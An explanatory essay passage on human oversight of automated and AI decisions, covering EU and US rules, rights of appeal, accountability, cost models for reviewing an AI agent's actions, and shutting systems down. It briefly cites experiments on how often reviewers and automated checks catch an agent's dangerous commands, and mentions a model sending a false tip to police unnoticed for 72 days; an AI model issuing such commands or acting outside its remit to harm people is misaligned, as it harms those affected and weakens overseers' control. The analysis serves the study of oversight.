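Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies can generally keep selling types of systems that are already on the market by then without meeting the new requirements, until they change the design significantly. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training, so companies must support their staff's understanding of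 AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

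*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA, which had given her a credit score, said that its business customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that when a score plays such a determining role, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

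Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation of their score. The agency would not have to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The ruling gives no figure for how much influence is too much. If a score is more accurate than the bank's staff, the staff will make fewer mistakes by following it. But the more closely they follow it, the stronger the argument that the score is the decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that negotiations over proposed amendments to the GDPR were continuing in summer 2026.

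US policy on autonomous weapons is just as flexible. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

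The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It also sets a kind of review threshold, since a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. It makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

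The military can change what counts as appropriate without changing the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews of it.

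Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, also avoids a single standard. According to The Business Times, its guidelines urge banks to match their controls to the risk and to how much they use AI. A separate framework covers how banks should authorise, record and escalate the actions of AI agents.

These rules reasonably don't set a numerical threshold, because the best one varies from company to company. But a company could claim that its oversight is "effective" without measuring whether its reviewers notice errors. Regulators could require companies to measure and report how many errors their reviewers catch, and still let them choose their own thresholds.

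### The right to contest a decision

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because the applicant's file contains a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. A reviewer who saw only the file would refuse the loan too. The applicant knows the debt isn't theirs, and a right to contest the decision lets them tell someone who can act on it.

When people can request a review, the affected person decides which cases get one, rather than a confidence score. This can also take much less staff time. If a bank refuses 10,000 applications and 3% of the applicants object, staff review 300 cases, most of which come with an argument or a new fact. People tend to improve on a system when they have relevant information it lacks, so these reviews may well be more useful than routine ones.

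But appeals correct only some mistakes. People don't appeal when a bank wrongly gives them a loan, and those with little time or confidence may not appeal when it wrongly refuses them one. Those who do appeal need to know the reasons for the refusal, which is why the CJEU cared about who could explain the score.

An appeal can have value even if the reviewer upholds the refusal. The applicant gets an answer to their argument and a reason they can challenge in court, which measures of accuracy don't capture. A second AI could also consider new evidence, and might do so more accurately than a person. The case for a human reviewer would then rest on the moral claim that people are owed a hearing from another person when a decision seriously affects them, which experiments on accuracy can't settle.

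### Someone to answer for the decision

An AI agent can produce an explanation for a decision, but only a person can face consequences for it, such as being questioned in court or losing their job. The Business Times accepts that a bank may need to keep a human checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

That exception needs limits, because a company could use it to defend any useless checkpoint. Accountability doesn't require someone to sign off on every case. The manager who sets a shop's $200 threshold can be accountable for all the refunds below it. FinCEN took this approach when it penalised a U.S. Bank executive over the caps on alerts. The executive was responsible for a system that kept investigators from seeing suspicious payments, despite not having personally overlooked them.

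### Values that the score leaves out

A decision may depend on things that a score doesn't predict. The bail algorithm predicted missed court dates and new arrests, but not whether a defendant would lose a job or a home while in jail. If a judge releases someone to prevent such a loss and the person misses a court date, a study of accuracy counts the release as a mistake, even though it may have been a reasonable choice.

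Other reasonable aims can't excuse every override. Angelova and colleagues looked for such aims behind the bail judges' decisions and found that most judges still did worse than the algorithm. Discretion also lets reviewers act on bad values, such as prejudice against a group.

If a value matters in many cases, it is usually better to write it into the rules. For example, a shop that wants to be generous to bereaved customers can tell its agent to accept late returns from them. Those customers then get the same treatment whichever clerk is on duty. Human discretion is most useful for considerations that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

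### Insurance against rare disasters

Review might also be worth paying for as protection against failures that past data do not show. Here is an invented example. A company's agent takes 100,000 actions a year, and 10 of them would each cost $1 million. Reviewing every action costs $200,000 in staff time, and the reviewers wrongly block good actions worth $500,000. The total cost of review is $700,000, and the possible harm is $10 million. Review therefore pays for itself if it catches more than

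700,000/10,000,000 = 7%

of the harm. Even the testers in Anthropic's experiment would be good enough, since they stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

Now suppose that the company already has an automated check that stops 89% of the harm, as auto mode did with the commands in that experiment. Only $1.1 million of harm is left for the reviewers to prevent, so they have to catch more than

700,000/1,100,000 = 64%

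of it. The calculation assumes that they still review all 100,000 actions at the same cost and that their catch rate doesn't fall when dangerous actions are this rare. It also assumes that the company cares only about its average loss. A company that one such disaster would bankrupt should be willing to pay more, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to claim.

The result depends most on whether the reviewer and the check miss the same dangerous actions. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of all dangerous actions. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the check's, the reviewer also prevents 70% of the harm that gets past the check. That is $770,000 of harm, slightly more than the review costs. If the reviewer catches only half of what the check misses, review prevents $550,000 of harm, which is $150,000 less than it costs. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the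 commands that auto mode missed.

The company also doesn't know how many dangerous actions to expect. The table shows what share of the remaining harm reviewers would have to catch.

| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Without an automated check | With a check that stops 89% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Review can't pay for itself |
| 10 | 7% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Past data may not show which row applies. If the company audited 3,000 random actions and found nothing wrong, the true rate of wrong actions could still be anywhere from 0 to about 100 per 100,000. So two people could accept the same audit and still disagree about whether every action needs review or none does.

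The company can avoid much of this problem by reviewing fewer actions. Suppose it escalates only the riskiest 5%, which contain half of the harm that gets past the check. If costs fall in proportion, review costs $35,000 and could prevent up to $550,000 of harm, so reviewers need to catch only about 6% of that harm to cover the cost. The insurance argument is much stronger for reviewing actions above a risk threshold than for reviewing everything, provided that the company can tell which actions are risky.

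An automated check built from past failures could overlook a completely new danger that an experienced person would recognise. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County did something like this when their tool received wrong data, but someone approving an agent's thousandth routine request may have less information and experience than they had.

### When oversight protects the system

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, Green argues, the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems.

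Suppose a welfare agency buys software that wrongly accuses many claimants of fraud. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker reviews every accusation. If the caseworkers approve nearly all of them, the review barely helps the claimants but gives the agency a better excuse for keeping the software.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls such review "procedural theater". In Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers, and then overlooked even obvious errors those systems made. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that reviewers lose their skill as the AI takes over the work, as Bainbridge argued in 1983. It points out that a law can guarantee someone the chance to step in, but not the ability to tell when they should.

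*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in saying there is no evidence that human oversight works as a safeguard. The Allegheny County workers are a counterexample, and in the fact-checking experiment, people improved on the AI when they judged only the statements on which its confidence was low. Green's criticism requires only that many agencies rely on oversight without knowing whether it works in their own offices.

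A human reviewer can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

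The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors charged the safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They did not charge Uber, even though its system's alert came too late for the operator to respond. The operator deserved some blame for not watching the road, but so did Uber for relying so heavily on one person's attention.

Elish's argument limits the case for making someone answerable for each decision. It is fair to hold reviewers responsible only if they had the information, time and authority to decide differently. A clerk who has ten seconds for each refund and needs a manager's permission to refuse one should not take the blame for a $35,000 mistake.

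### Proving that oversight works

Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. The World Economic Forum similarly but more narrowly suggests that rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system. It also wants reviewers to practise regularly without the system.

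For common errors, evidence on whether review helps is not hard to collect. Before the software affects anyone, an agency could test its caseworkers with planted errors and also count the correct recommendations they reject. If the agency doesn't have the budget for this test, it probably can't give caseworkers enough time for each case either.

Testing whether reviewers catch rare disasters is harder, because no trial of reasonable length will contain enough of them, and planted ones may be easier to spot than real ones. Under a strict version of Green's rule, an agency could not count on human review to prevent such disasters and would have to limit what the software can do, for instance by never letting it cut off someone's benefits.

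Requiring proof also does harm if the alternative is worse. In the child-protection trial, children whose cases came with a risk score had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If a county had to wait two years for evidence about its own reviewers, some children might suffer injuries that the tool would have helped prevent. Nobody asks caseworkers who decide without an algorithm to prove that they are accurate, either. A sensible compromise would be to let agencies start with a small, randomly chosen share of cases and expand only if the results are good, which would also produce the evidence that Green wants.

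A right to a hearing also should not be judged by how many errors it catches, because it has other purposes. An agency can still check whether its hearings are genuine. It could report how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often the reviewer changes the outcome, and have an independent expert examine a sample of the rejected appeals. If the expert finds that 60 of 500 should have succeeded and the agency reversed none, the hearing is a formality.

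Green's second step suits public agencies better than private companies, which have no voters to ask. A regulator could approve the companies' evidence instead. US military policy is moving in another direction. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum makes the military's own chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for its use of AI.

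### Reviewing cases and controlling the system

Most of the evidence against human review is about people judging one case at a time. Controlling the whole system is a different job, which includes auditing its results, changing its threshold, limiting what it may do and shutting it down. Article 14 lists the power to override a single output separately from the power to stop the system, and the Department of Defense requires the ability to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways.

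The weaknesses that experiments found in reviewers matter less when people review a system's results over time. A manager who examines a month of refunds can see patterns that no single case reveals, take a week to think and ask an expert, rather than having a few seconds to notice one bad refund among a hundred good ones. The manager's work also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of cases. When Waymo's cars drove into construction zones without asking for help, its remote workers had no requests to answer, but California could still bar the cars from freeways.

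The power to stop the system can also make case review more valuable. Return to the company with ten possible $1 million disasters and no automated check, and suppose that all ten come from the same fault, such as a wrong exchange rate, and happen one after another. A reviewer who has a 13.6% chance of catching each one, and can only block that one action, prevents $1.36 million of harm on average. If the reviewer can instead shut down the agent after the first catch, the expected number of disasters is

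0.864 + 0.864² + … + 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 4.9,

so the same person now prevents about $5.1 million of harm. This assumes that the chances of catching each disaster are independent and that stopping the agent is cheap. A robotaxi company that stopped every car at once could block ambulances, which is why Article 14 asks for a stop "in a safe state".

The evidence that people control whole systems well is weak because it comes mostly from individual cases instead of experiments, and some of those cases are discouraging. For years, tests by U.S. Bank's staff showed that its thresholds were too tight, and the bank stopped the tests instead of changing the thresholds. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the police. Controlling the whole system is also too slow to prevent the first irreversible mistake, so a company still needs a person to approve actions such as deleting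 a customer database before they happen.

Controlling the system also depends on someone looking at individual cases. If a company stops reviewing cases because its reviewers don't improve the decisions, it should still audit a random sample, including some cases the system was confident about. Otherwise, the people who can shut the system down may not find out that they need to.
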